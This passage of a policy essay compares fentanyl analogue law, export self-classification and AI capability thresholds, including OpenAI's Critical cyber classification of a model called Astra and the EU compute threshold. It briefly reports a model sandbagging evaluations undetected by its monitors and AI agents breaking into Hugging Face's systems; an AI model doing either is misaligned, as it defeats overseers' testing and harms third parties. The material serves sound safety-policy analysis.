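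The effect of China's law is about as uncertain as that of the American order. American customs officers seized fentanyl or its analogues arriving from China 352 times in fiscal year 2018 and 10 times in the first ten months of fiscal year 2020, while seizures from Mexico rose from 220 to 669. But seizures from China had begun to fall before the law took effect, and the customs data do not separate fentanyl from its analogues.

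### Training compute as a structural rule

A threshold for training compute is the closest AI counterpart. The number of operations used to train a model, like a molecule's structure, doesn't depend on how it performs in a test. A developer can estimate that number before training starts, just as a chemist can classify a molecule from a drawing. The threshold therefore covers models that nobody has trained yet, without an official having to name them.

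A pure version of this view would put every model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP in the class, without exception. The EU's AI Act is less rigid. It lets a provider argue for an exception, which in effect gives harmless models a way out of the class that the American fentanyl statute doesn't give harmless substances. It also lets the Commission designate dangerous models that fall below the threshold. Both provisions bring a model's abilities back into the decision. How often they are needed depends on how closely compute tracks ability.

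The two kinds of rule also differ in how they can be checked. A chemist can work out a molecule's structure from the powder itself, whatever the seller claims, but nobody can determine training compute from a finished model in the same way. Suppose two models have 100 billion parameters each, and one was trained on 10 trillion tokens and the other on 20 trillion. By the usual rule of thumb, the first took 6 × 10^24 operations and the second 1.2 × 10^25, so they are on opposite sides of the EU's threshold. Stored in the same format, the two files are the same size and have the same layout. An official who has only the files can count the parameters, but she needs the developer's training records to find the number of tokens.

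## The view that effects or abilities should decide

Legislators control opioids because of what the drugs do to people, and they regulate powerful AI models because of what people could do with them. A drug's structure and a model's training compute are stand-ins for these effects and abilities. It therefore seems natural to let the effects or abilities themselves decide whether an item belongs to the class.

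A drug's chemical structure is a poor guide to its strength. GAO explains that carfentanil differs from fentanyl by only six atoms but is about 100 times as potent. *An Expiration Date for Temporary Control of Fentanyl Analogues* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) describes a 2019 bill in Congress that would have defined a class by how opioids work. The bill would have added to Schedule I all "mu opioid receptor agonists", which are substances that activate the receptor through which morphine acts. That definition covers opioids that activate the receptor even if they look nothing like fentanyl, but not the overdose remedy naloxone, which occupies the receptor without activating it.

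Even this definition is only an indirect test of harm. Loperamide, an over-the-counter diarrhoea drug, activates the same receptor but barely reaches the brain at normal doses. Congress eventually defined the class by chemical structure.

### Proof under the Federal Analogue Act

American law has made effects part of the test for some drugs since the Federal Analogue Act of 1986. Under the Act, a court can treat an unscheduled substance as a Schedule I drug, but only in the case before it. The prosecutor must prove that the substance's chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a drug in Schedule I or II. The prosecutor must also prove either that its stimulant, depressant or hallucinogenic effect is substantially similar or greater, or that the seller claimed or intended such an effect. The substance must also have been intended for human consumption, and the defendant must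 have had the required knowledge of it.

Lawyers have argued over whether structure and effect are both necessary. The statute's wording is ambiguous, and the Congressional Research Service joins the two conditions with "or", while GAO uses "and". Most courts have required both. In *United States v. Hodge* (2003), the supposed crack cocaine was a mixture of candle wax and flour. The appeals court held that the mixture was not an analogue of cocaine because its structure was nothing like cocaine's, though it would have qualified if a claimed effect were enough. On this reading, a substance can be excluded for lacking the effect, but a dangerous effect is not enough to include one whose structure is unfamiliar.

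In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the prosecutor must prove either that the defendant knew the substance was controlled, even if he did not know what it was, or that he knew which substance it was and knew the features that make it an analogue. Proof is easier for a scheduled drug such as heroin, because a dealer who knows he is selling heroin is guilty even if he does not know that the law lists it.

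Questions about structure and effect usually require expert witnesses. A chemist compares drawings of the two molecules and explains their similarities and differences. Software can calculate a similarity score, but different methods give different scores for the same pair, and the Act sets no threshold. A pharmacologist then testifies about the effect. Federal drug investigators told GAO that no test can settle this point because researchers cannot ethically give the substance to people, so the expert has to extrapolate. The defence can call its own chemist and pharmacologist to argue the opposite, and the jurors choose between them.

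In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), a federal court in Colorado had to decide whether alpha-ethyltryptamine (AET) was an analogue of the hallucinogens DMT and DET. All three molecules have the same core, but chemists disagreed about how much their differences mattered, and the judge found that they had no agreed method for deciding. He ruled that AET was not substantially similar to either drug and that the Act was too vague to apply to it. The DEA put AET in Schedule I by name the following year. Other courts have mostly rejected the argument that the Act is too vague.

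Juries can also disagree with one another. Justice Department officials told GAO about three prosecutions over one substance, which GAO does not name. It was found to be an analogue in two of them but not in the third. A jury's finding of fact binds only the parties to that case, so someone who sells the same powder in two cities can be convicted in one and acquitted in the other.

Officials at several offices said they avoid using the Act when they can and instead charge the defendant over a scheduled drug found in the same case. At least 143 of the 194 fentanyl analogue cases that federal prosecutors recorded in fiscal year 2019 included a Schedule I drug. That fits their account, but dealers often sell mixtures anyway, and many of the analogues had already been scheduled by then.

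Civil rights groups see the burden of proof as a strength. All five that GAO interviewed objected that controlling fentanyl's relatives as a class means the government no longer has to prove a harmful effect. A defendant whose powder is inert can use that as a defence under the Analogue Act but not under the fentanyl class.

### From threat model to judgement

AI capability categories take the idea further, because a model can belong to one without resembling any other model. The most detailed procedures are in the safety frameworks that large developers wrote for themselves. These frameworks now have some legal weight. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes them as a foundation for the EU's AI Act and for state laws in California and New York, and OpenAI (2026) has published a separate document that applies parts of its framework to the Californian and European rules.

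A developer starts with a threat model, an account of who might use an AI model to cause harm, how they might do it, and what stops them now. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, for which Anthropic considers scarce expertise the main barrier. A model crosses the threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds. Anthropic compares this with what the team could do using the best AI models of 2023. Because that date is fixed, a model that crosses the threshold stays above it even if its abilities become ordinary, whereas the EU's standard rises with the most advanced models.

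Next, testers choose tasks that stand in for the threat. They cannot let anyone build a biological weapon, so they use substitutes such as expert-written questions and planning exercises. Hacking tests can be much more realistic, because a model can attack real software in an isolated environment.

A low score may only mean that testers didn't try hard enough to bring out the model's abilities. This work, called elicitation, involves giving the model tools, trying different prompts and sometimes training it further, usually with its safeguards reduced. Anthropic once had a rule of using 1% of compute for elicitation, but in 2024 it switched to matching the effort it expects from real adversaries. A model might also deliberately underperform. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model could do this without its monitors noticing when testers pushed it to evade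 them.

The testers then compare the scores with the threshold, usually leaving some margin. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and sets an alert threshold below each to give itself time to prepare. In 2025 its Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for a cyberattack level, but the company judged that it had not reached the level itself. Anthropic used to require a sixfold buffer, but dropped it because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be.

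The last step is a judgement by named people. At Anthropic, specialists draft a risk report, colleagues look for weaknesses in it, and the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decide whether the assessment is adequate. The board and the company's oversight trust usually learn of the decision afterwards. They have to approve it only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks. At OpenAI, an internal group of company leaders recommends safeguards. A state institute can go through the same steps, from threat model to score, but Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, cannot impose a classification on the developer.

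### OpenAI's decision on Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* distinguishes two levels of dangerous ability. The company will not release a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. At the Critical level, it must also sufficiently reduce that risk while the model is in development.

A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level for Astra, which was still in development. Although it had not finished testing, the company paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security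 requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring every use of it as an agent.

Over the next few weeks OpenAI gathered more evidence, described in its *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can write attacks for known flaws. That result is hard to interpret, because the model may have seen the answers in training and because a perfect score doesn't show what harder tasks the model could do. So the testers built a new set from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert-led tests, it found new flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and combined them into working attacks.

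On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, and it released the model two days later with extra safeguards. The threshold refers to "many" critical systems, but the evidence OpenAI published covers only a few kinds of software. The scores alone therefore did not determine the answer. Applying them to other systems takes expert judgement, as it does when a pharmacologist infers a drug's effects in people from its effects in animals. The inference seems reasonable, since browsers and operating systems are among the best-defended software.

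Anthropic had made a similar decision in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help with weapons. It had not established that the model had reached the threshold for those safeguards.

### The price of "cannot rule out"

A precautionary standard reduces wrong exclusions and accepts more wrong inclusions in exchange. Suppose that p is the probability that a model has the dangerous ability, E is the cost of wrongly excluding it and I is the cost of wrongly including it. Restricting the model is the better choice when

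p × E > (1 − p) × I, or equivalently p > I ÷ (I + E)

If the two errors are equally bad, the model should be restricted when p is above 50%. If a wrong exclusion is 99 times as bad as a wrong inclusion, the cut-off falls to 1 ÷ 100, or 1%. For models at that cut-off, 99 of every 100 restrictions would be unnecessary, but the policy would still be justified. Criminal courts assume roughly the opposite, that a wrongful conviction is much worse than a wrongful acquittal, so a prosecutor could never win by showing that she cannot rule out that a powder is an analogue.

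OpenAI did not publish a value of p for Astra. Taken literally, "cannot rule out" would cover almost any model, because no set of tests can prove that an ability is absent. In practice it seems to mean that the results have become too strong for testers to argue convincingly that the model falls short of the threshold. Anthropic adopted a version of this standard in 2024, when it began to require a positive argument that a model is far enough from a threshold.

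The standard also affects a developer's incentive to test. If a model were restricted only after it was proved dangerous, a company could avoid restrictions by testing very little. When the company has to rule the danger out, missing evidence counts against it, so it has a reason to run more tests. It can still run weak tests, however, and present the low scores as evidence that the model is safe.

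OpenAI's precautions were burdensome. Eleven days after the announcement, a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it covered. The classification did not cause all of this burden, because some of it followed from a separate incident in which OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

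Astra's classification also burdened users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted the limits would block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own vulnerabilities. OpenAI also expected its safeguards to interrupt some tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Later tests supported Astra's classification, but wrongly including a model would cause the same disruption for no benefit, and some of the flaws that defenders would have found with it would stay open to attackers.

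The uncertainty over Astra lasted 25 days, and OpenAI could have lifted the restrictions if the later tests had come out differently. A precautionary classification is easier to defend when it is short and reversible, and when the party it burdens most is also the one that can produce the missing evidence.

### The charge of vagueness

Critics of capability thresholds make much the same complaint as the judge in the AET case. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, calls the High threshold for cybersecurity "pretty vague". It also objects that the threshold refers to automating attacks, when a model could greatly help human attackers long before it automates anything.

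Anthropic replies that a fixed test would be clear but often wrong. Tests chosen in advance may miss new risks or restrict models that are far from dangerous, and the company's most accurate tests change too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. Saturated benchmarks such as ExploitBench support this argument. If OpenAI had written an ExploitBench score into its framework, that score would have stopped distinguishing between the strongest models once they reached 100%.

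Numbers don't remove the need for interpretation either. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research, and a model can cross it by contributing to a doubling of the rate of progress. If progress normally amounts to a ninefold gain in a year, doubling the rate would fit two years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). In July 2026 Anthropic still had to clarify that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research while other factors slowed it by the same amount. It conceded that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

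Defenders of the Analogue Act argue instead that the prosecutor has to prove what the defendant knew, so the Act is less likely to trap someone who could not have realised that his product was covered. The Supreme Court accepted this argument in *McFadden*. AI developers can make a weaker version of it, since a company that has just tested its model knows more about the model's abilities than anyone else.

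Neither reply helps an outsider predict how a developer will classify a borderline model. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026 and reworded two thresholds in that time. It accepts that companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and it thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers have to make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes that developers produce structured safety arguments before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI acknowledges that such arguments are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge at each level.

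## The view that makers and exporters should classify their own goods

AI developers decide for themselves whether their models have crossed the thresholds in their safety frameworks. Exporters have similarly classified their own goods for decades, though they apply a list written by a government. According to the fourth view, makers and exporters should classify their own goods, and officials should rule only on doubtful cases.

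### Why leave it to the maker

The maker has the design files, test results and engineers, so even an official can classify an item only from what the maker sends. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security licenses exports of most dual-use goods (civilian products with possible military uses). It warns companies seeking a ruling that sales brochures may not cover every relevant parameter, and that it can't finish a classification without that information.

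Having the government classify every item would also require too many requests. The bureau normally accepts no more than six items per request, so a supplier with 30,000 products would have to file 5,000 requests, and more whenever it redesigned a product or the government changed the list. Most of these requests would concern goods that nobody has ever thought of controlling. Mondaq's *Export Jurisdiction and Classification Quick Reference Guide* advises that the exporter's own determination is enough in most cases.

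But the exporter also decides which cases are doubtful. A company that expects to lose a sale if it needs a licence has a reason not to ask, though only data could show how often this leads to wrong classifications. The argument that exporters know their goods best is also weaker for those that are not makers, such as a trading company that buys pumps from one firm and sells them to another. Even an engineer who knows a pump thoroughly may never have read a control list.

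### A thermal camera under American rules

Suppose an American company wants to export a handheld thermal camera that builders use to find heat leaks in walls. It has an uncooled infrared sensor and records 30 images a second. Soldiers use similar sensors to see at night.

The company has to start with the U.S. Munitions List, which the State Department administers. If that list describes the camera, even in a catch-all paragraph, the State Department controls it and the company doesn't need to check the Commerce list. The Munitions List has a category for military imaging equipment, but a camera designed for building inspectors probably falls outside it.

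The company then follows the steps in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 774* to check the Commerce Control List. It first picks one of ten categories (here category 6, sensors and lasers) and one of five product groups (here A, equipment). Next it checks the entries for military and space items that the government moved from the Munitions List, because these override the others.

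Some of those entries also cover unnamed parts that are "specially designed" for a listed item. The test for such parts has two stages, informally called "catch" and "release". For example, a screw made for a military camera is caught because it is a part for use in that camera, then released because the definition exempts ordinary fasteners.

If none of these entries fits, the company reads through the rest of group 6A from the beginning. Each entry has a five-character Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Entry 6A003 covers cameras, including those with this kind of sensor, but a note exempts cameras that record no more than nine images a second. The company's camera records 30, so its ECCN is 6A003.

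A version limited to nine images a second would fall under 6A993, which has lighter controls. The two versions might differ only in their software. A brochure advertising "smooth video" would not help an official tell them apart, but the company's engineers know each version's frame rate.

An item is designated EAR99 if the Commerce Department regulates it but no entry describes it. An ordinary glass thermometer would probably be EAR99. Most EAR99 goods can be exported without a licence, though not to every buyer or for every use.

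American rules require exporters to keep export records for five years. A useful file on the camera would include the measured frame rate, the software version, the date of the list the company used and the reasons for rejecting other entries. The date matters because classification numbers can change, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Classify your item* points out. The company would also need to classify the camera again after a software update that speeds it up.

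### Routes to an official answer

A company that is unsure how to classify a product can ask the Commerce Department for a classification. The company must recommend a classification and explain it, or say what stopped it from reaching one. If it is unsure which department controls the product, it can ask the State Department for a commodity jurisdiction determination. In the European Union, a trader can apply to a national customs authority for binding tariff information, a ruling on the product's customs code.

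| | Commerce classification | State jurisdiction determination | EU binding tariff information |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Question** | Which Commerce entry covers the item, if any | Whether the Munitions List covers it | Which tariff code applies |
| **Who is bound** | In practice Commerce and the applicant, but not the State Department | The applicant and US agencies | The holder and customs authorities in all member states |
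| **Time** | 14 calendar days | No firm limit, but the applicant can ask for faster handling after 45 days | Normally 120 days after the authority accepts the application |
| **Appeal** | To a Commerce under secretary, within 45 days | To two successive levels of State Department officials | Under the law of the member state that ruled |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 750.2 Processing of Classification Requests and Advisory Opinions* sets the 14-day period, but exporters often wait longer. It also allows 30 days for an advisory opinion, which can cover wider questions, such as whether a particular sale needs a licence. A favourable opinion does not oblige the bureau to grant a licence.

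A Commerce classification does not prove that an item is under Commerce control. Suppose the bureau tells the camera company that its product belongs in 6A003, and the State Department later finds that the Munitions List covered it all along. The company cannot use the bureau's answer to show that the camera was under Commerce control. The bureau amended its regulations to make this clear in *The Jurisdictional Scope of Commodity Classification Determinations and Advisory Opinions* (2010), and applied the point to answers it had already given. An exporter therefore has to work out on its own which department controls an item before asking Commerce to classify it. The Commerce, State and Defense Departments do have to agree in one narrow case, when a company asks the government to disregard minor changes to a part that would otherwise count as specially designed.

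Binding tariff information is the firmest of the three answers, since it lasts three years and holds in every member state. But it would establish only whether customs treats the device as a camera or as a measuring instrument, not whether the device needs an export licence. American ECCNs are likewise unrelated to tariff codes.

EU tariff rulings also go into a public database, where a competitor can look up how customs treated a similar product. The Commerce Department has published only selected opinions, such as a 2023 interpretation of the word "gene" in an entry on genetic material, and has removed details from some of them. Two American exporters can therefore classify the same product differently without either finding out.

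Japan also makes the exporter responsible, but its companies rely more on standard paperwork. Manufacturers commonly fill in a form that compares a product with the relevant entry, parameter by parameter, and pass it to the exporter. Customs officers may ask to see it. American exporters can also ask the maker for a classification number, but the number alone doesn't show how the maker arrived at it. The Japanese form lets a trading company or customs officer check the reasoning against the product's specifications, though both still depend on the maker's figures.

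### An American entry for AI models

The Commerce Department extended self-classification to AI models in January 2025, when it created ECCN 4E091. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the entry covers the weights of closed models (those with unpublished weights) trained with more than 10^26 operations. The example model was trained with 1.2 × 10^25 operations, well below that threshold.

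A model above the compute threshold can still fall outside the entry if training it took less compute than a developer would need to match the most advanced published model. Ability is measured by an average of widely used benchmarks, and the Bureau of Industry and Security accepts requests to confirm that a model qualifies. For instance, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would be outside the entry if matching the best published model would take 3 × 10^26. The developer knows the first number exactly but can only estimate the second, which also depends on which benchmarks go into the average.

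Developers have had little need to make this calculation. The department told its enforcement staff in May 2025 not to enforce the rule, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. Another law firm, Pillsbury, warns that the rule is still codified and legally in effect, and advises exporters to keep checking their transactions against it.

### Estimating compute under the EU's AI Act

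The EU requires a developer to do its sums before it starts training. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) reason that companies have to reserve computing power in advance, so they can estimate the total before the main training run. The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the running time in seconds, H each chip's peak speed and U the share of that speed it achieves on average. Suppose the company behind the example model plans to run 10,000 chips for 35 days, or about 3.02 million seconds. Each chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second and achieves 40% of it:

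10,000 × (3.02 × 10^6) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

This is consistent with the estimate from parameters and tokens. If the two estimates differed widely, the company would have reason to look for a mistake.

Deciding what to count is harder. The provider generally includes all compute that contributes to the model's abilities. If it generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best ten, it has to count the compute used to generate all 100. It can leave out safety tests and failed experiments that only taught its staff something. It can also leave out the compute used to train a larger model that it distils into this one, contrary to what the law blog Technology's Legal Edge reported.

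The Commission accepts any method that the provider believes to be accurate within 30% of the reported figure. For the example model, the true value could therefore be between 0.84 × 10^25 and 1.56 × 10^25, a range that includes the threshold. The tolerance matters more for estimates just below the threshold, because a provider that honestly estimates 0.9 × 10^25 does not have to notify anyone, although the true figure could be as high as 1.17 × 10^25. The provider must still monitor its compute during and after training, and notify the Commission if the total is going to pass 10^25.

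The provider must give notice within two weeks of knowing that the model will meet the threshold, which may be before training has begun. The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains how the provider reached it. An American exporter, by contrast, can usually classify its camera itself and keep the record without submitting it.

### Arguing a model out of the class

A provider seeking an exception can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, or that it poses no systemic risk for some other reason. Since the model may not exist yet, the provider can include forecasts of its abilities as evidence, for example from smaller models trained in the same way. The Commission strongly advises providers to describe the model's design, training data and expected use of tools.

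A provider that disputes its model's abilities has to succeed in "manifestly calling into question" the presumption, which sounds demanding. How far the model exceeds the threshold also matters. The example company, whose model is 20% over, has a better chance than a rival whose model is at ten times the threshold, and its case should get stronger as the leading models improve.

A provider cannot use safeguards, such as training its model to refuse dangerous requests, to argue that the model belongs outside the class. The Commission reasons that such a model still poses systemic risks, which the provider has to keep managing. This seems right for a class defined by ability, since a user may get around the refusals.

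The Commission has to send the provider a draft decision and hear its reply before rejecting the arguments. The extra duties continue while the Commission decides. If it accepts the arguments, the duties end only when it notifies the provider. The provider must then notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can reverse its decision.

The Commission can also designate a model itself in two situations. The first is when the model is below the compute threshold but has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Act's criteria for this include the model's size, benchmark results and reach, and a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The duties start when the Commission informs the provider. The second situation is when the provider should have notified the Commission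 and did not. The duties then date from when the model met the condition, so the provider gains no legal advantage by staying silent, and it may also be fined. In either case, the provider can challenge the decision in the EU's courts, normally within two months. This is quicker than the Act's own reassessment, which has a six-month wait.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026, mainly to delay rules for high-risk AI systems. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, notes that the amendment did not roll back anything already in force. The consolidated text keeps the 10^25 presumption, and the Commission can still adjust the threshold or add benchmarks through secondary legislation. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, the Commission had not requested technical standards for general-purpose models by October 2026.

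Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but its capacity to check their figures is limited. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began, as Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The AI Office now also has a whistleblower tool, according to Mätzler. This may be as useful as the evaluators for finding a model whose provider never notified the Commission, because the company's own employees are the most likely to know how long the chips ran.

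## Can a laboratory prove membership without a reference sample?

Unlike a company that exports a thermal camera and knows what it has made, a forensic chemist with an unlabelled powder has to find out what it is, and she may be the first person in the country to test that substance. If the law requires a match with a reference sample, she can't prove membership until somebody makes one. If the law defines the class by structure alone, she doesn't need a sample, but she has to be able to work out the structure from the powder itself.

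Chemists can prove that a substance belongs to a controlled class without a reference sample if they have the right instrument and enough reasonably pure material. Most laboratories that test American street drugs probably can't, because they don't have the instrument and much of what they receive is mixed with other substances.

The best recent evidence on these laboratories is a GAO review, conducted between September 2024 and February 2026, of how they analyse drugs that have appeared since 2019. GAO found that scientists usually cannot confirm what a new drug is without a reference standard, even when an instrument detects it. In the southwest, mid-Atlantic and southeast, GAO staff visited six federal laboratories and visited or interviewed 15 state and local ones. All 21 confirm drugs with a gas chromatograph-mass spectrometer. GAO chose regions with many laboratories instead of sampling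 at random, so its counts describe only these 21.

### Why isomers look alike

A mass spectrometer in effect weighs the pieces of a broken molecule. Replacing a hydrogen atom with a fluorine atom makes a piece 18 units heavier, so the spectrum usually shows which part of a fentanyl-like molecule carries the fluorine. Ortho-fluorofentanyl and para-fluorofentanyl carry it at different positions on the same ring. That ring rarely breaks, so the piece containing it weighs the same in both. The two spectra therefore have largely the same peaks and differ mainly in the peaks' heights.

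Peak heights also vary for a single drug. Adeoye and Jackson's 2025 study, *Application of the expert algorithm for substance identification (EASI)*, measured valerylfentanyl on one instrument over several months. One peak ranged from about 13% to 58% of the height of the tallest peak. That much variation can easily hide a small difference between two isomers. In an earlier experiment that the study cites, an ordinary library search had an error rate of 30.5% on fluorofentanyl isomers.

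A high-resolution mass spectrometer can help a chemist work out a molecule's formula. For example, one carbon and one oxygen atom together weigh 27.995 units, while two carbons and four hydrogens weigh 28.031. An ordinary instrument records both as 28. A good high-resolution instrument is accurate to about 0.002 units for a molecule the size of fluorofentanyl, so it can tell the two combinations apart. It cannot distinguish isomers by mass, because they have the same formula and therefore exactly the same mass.

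An analyst may still be able to separate isomers before they reach the mass spectrometer. *Emerging Novel Psychoactive Substances (2020–2025)* (2025), a review from the University of Belgrade, concludes that whether a laboratory can tell two isomers apart now depends more on the choice of separation column than on the spectrum. Field, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Development and comparison of reversed-phase ultra high-performance liquid chromatography (RP-UHPLC)*, separated 26 substances that included ten fluorofentanyl isomers and close relatives. Their best method used liquid chromatography under strongly alkaline conditions. Acidic and near-neutral conditions failed to separate many of the isomers.

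Separating the isomers doesn't identify them, though. If a compound leaves the column after 6.4 minutes, the chemist needs a reference standard to know which isomer leaves at that time. Infrared detectors have a similar limitation. Ferguson, Tupik and colleagues, a group that includes DEA chemists, report that infrared spectra may distinguish fentanyl isomers whose mass spectra are indistinguishable, but a chemist normally interprets an infrared spectrum by comparing it with a library of known spectra.

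### Working out a structure with magnetic resonance

Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) can establish a substance's structure without a reference sample. The chemist dissolves the substance, places it in a strong magnet and exposes it to radio waves. Certain atomic nuclei, including those of hydrogen and fluorine, absorb the waves at frequencies that depend on the atoms around them. The chemist can use these frequencies to work out which atoms are neighbours and, once she has identified enough of them, the structure of the whole molecule.

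For some isomers, counting the signals is almost enough. The ring that carries the fluorine in ortho- and para-fluorofentanyl has four hydrogen atoms. In the para version, the fluorine is directly opposite the point where the ring joins the rest of the molecule. The two halves of the ring mirror each other, so the four hydrogens form two matching pairs and give two signals. In the ortho version, the fluorine is next to the joining point, all four hydrogens have different surroundings, and there are four signals. A chemist can predict both counts from a drawing without ever having handled either drug. (The meta version also gives four signals, so she has to separate it from the ortho version by other means, such as how neighbouring nuclei split each other's signals.)

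*Drug-Checking and Monitoring New Psychoactive Substances*, published in February 2025, describes how laboratories in several countries identified an opioid without any reference material. The drug was missing from their database. They combined mass spectrometry, NMR and software to identify it as U-48800, which has close positional isomers. The study describes the result as unequivocal and recommends the method for telling controlled isomers from uncontrolled ones.

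NMR needs a clean sample, so a chemist who receives a mixture has to purify it first and may not have enough left to test. The instruments are also expensive to buy and maintain, and they need staff who can interpret complicated data. GAO found that the state and local laboratories it visited generally don't have NMR instruments. The main users it observed were federal research laboratories, such as those of the DEA and the Postal Inspection Service.

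Smaller instruments may eventually help. Field and colleagues describe earlier work in which a low-field NMR instrument tuned to fluorine distinguished two fluorofentanyl isomers that gas chromatography could not separate. It could detect the drugs when they made up only 2.4% of a heroin sample, because heroin contains no fluorine and so gives no interfering signal. This advantage does not extend to the many new drugs without fluorine.

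### What software can infer

If nobody has measured a substance, a computer can predict its spectrum. The chemist then compares the powder's spectrum with predictions for many candidate structures. Jonathan Forman of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory presented this approach to the OPCW's scientific advisers in 2022, according to OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at Its Thirty-Fifth Session* (2022). The approach is attractive because it can cover compounds missing from libraries of measured spectra. Those libraries typically hold between 10,000 and 100,000 structures, while the public database PubChem lists about 100 million compounds, so even a large library covers about 0.1% of them.

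The predictions are least reliable for unfamiliar molecules, the ones for which a laboratory most needs them. *Mapping the Edges of Mass Spectral Prediction* (Brown, Allgair and Kryštůfek, 2025) tested one prediction program on amino acids and found that its spectra were inaccurate for those outside its training data.

Other programs propose a structure directly from the spectrum. Asher, Stienstra and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Depend on Specialist Tools*, tested this on 100 compounds, half with at least 100 linked articles in the medical database PubMed and half with none. They gave the language model Claude Opus 5 each compound's mass spectrum and molecular formula and asked for the structure. Without tools, the model's first answer was right for 26 of the 50 compounds with linked articles and one of the 50 without. This suggests that the model relied mostly on its training data and made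 little use of the spectrum.

Specialist programs that generate candidate structures raised the score on undocumented compounds to between 12% and 38%. The best publicly available program reached 26%. The 38% came from a private model owned by Matterworks, which employs all the researchers. When a program's candidates included the true structure of an undocumented compound, Claude ranked it first in 67% to 95% of cases. Most failures happened because neither Claude nor its tools had proposed the right structure.

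A newly invented drug is probably closer to the undocumented compounds, but a forensic chemist often has information that the test excluded. For instance, she may know that the powder came from a fentanyl dealer, which greatly narrows the candidates.

Software does better with NMR data. In *How Claude performs on NMR prediction and structure elucidation*, a study for Anthropic, Kamber (2026) tested the earlier Claude Opus 4.7. According to Asher and colleagues' summary, the model found the right structure in at least two of three attempts for each of 15 problems, all based on compounds published after its training. It had the molecular formula each time and, for the seven hardest problems, the starting material too. The result is impressive, but a test this small is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 20%.

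Hu, Tubb and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Automated NMR Structure Elucidation*, ran a much larger test at Stanford, on about 202,000 molecules. Using NMR spectra alone, their program ranked the right structure first 38.9% of the time. When they also gave the program a list of chemicals that could have reacted to form the molecule, that figure rose to 85.4%, and the right structure was in its top 15 answers 95.4% of the time. Chemists may have this information when they are called to an illegal drug laboratory, but usually not when they receive a parcel from an airport.

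The same experiment suggests caution with isomers. The program became somewhat less accurate when one of those chemicals was almost identical to the target molecule, partly because it sometimes gave that chemical as its answer. Crime laboratories have the most trouble with almost identical molecules.

Statistics can at least reduce the number of laboratories that need a sample of an isomer, once somebody has measured it. Adeoye and Jackson wrote a program that models how the peaks in a drug's spectrum rise and fall together, so it can identify the drug even when individual peak heights shift. They tested it on more than 57,000 spectra of 76 fentanyl relatives from ten laboratories. It distinguished isovalerylfentanyl from its two closest isomers with 96.7% accuracy and no false matches. They calculated a likelihood ratio above 4,200, meaning that a positive result is over 4,200 times as likely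 if the drug is isovalerylfentanyl as if it is one of the other two.

A court should probably treat that ratio as an upper estimate. The researchers set the program's threshold so that their own data would produce no false matches, and new data may produce some. Each run of the instrument also produced 15 to 20 spectra, so the roughly 4,300 spectra of the other two isomers came from 200 to 300 runs. If spectra from the same run tend to succeed or fail together, the rate of false matches could be about 1%, and the likelihood ratio would be closer to 100. The program also had to be trained on authenticated samples, so someone still needed reference samples to develop the method.

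### When the law needs the exact isomer

Suppose a chemist shows that a powder is fentanyl with one fluorine atom on one of its rings, but cannot tell where on the ring. Field and colleagues studied seven isomers that fit this description. All seven are in Schedule I in the United States, because each either has its own entry or fits the fentanyl class. The chemist has therefore proved what the prosecutor needs without identifying the exact substance. If Schedule I covered only the para isomer, she would have to rule out the other six, which could mean buying seven reference standards.

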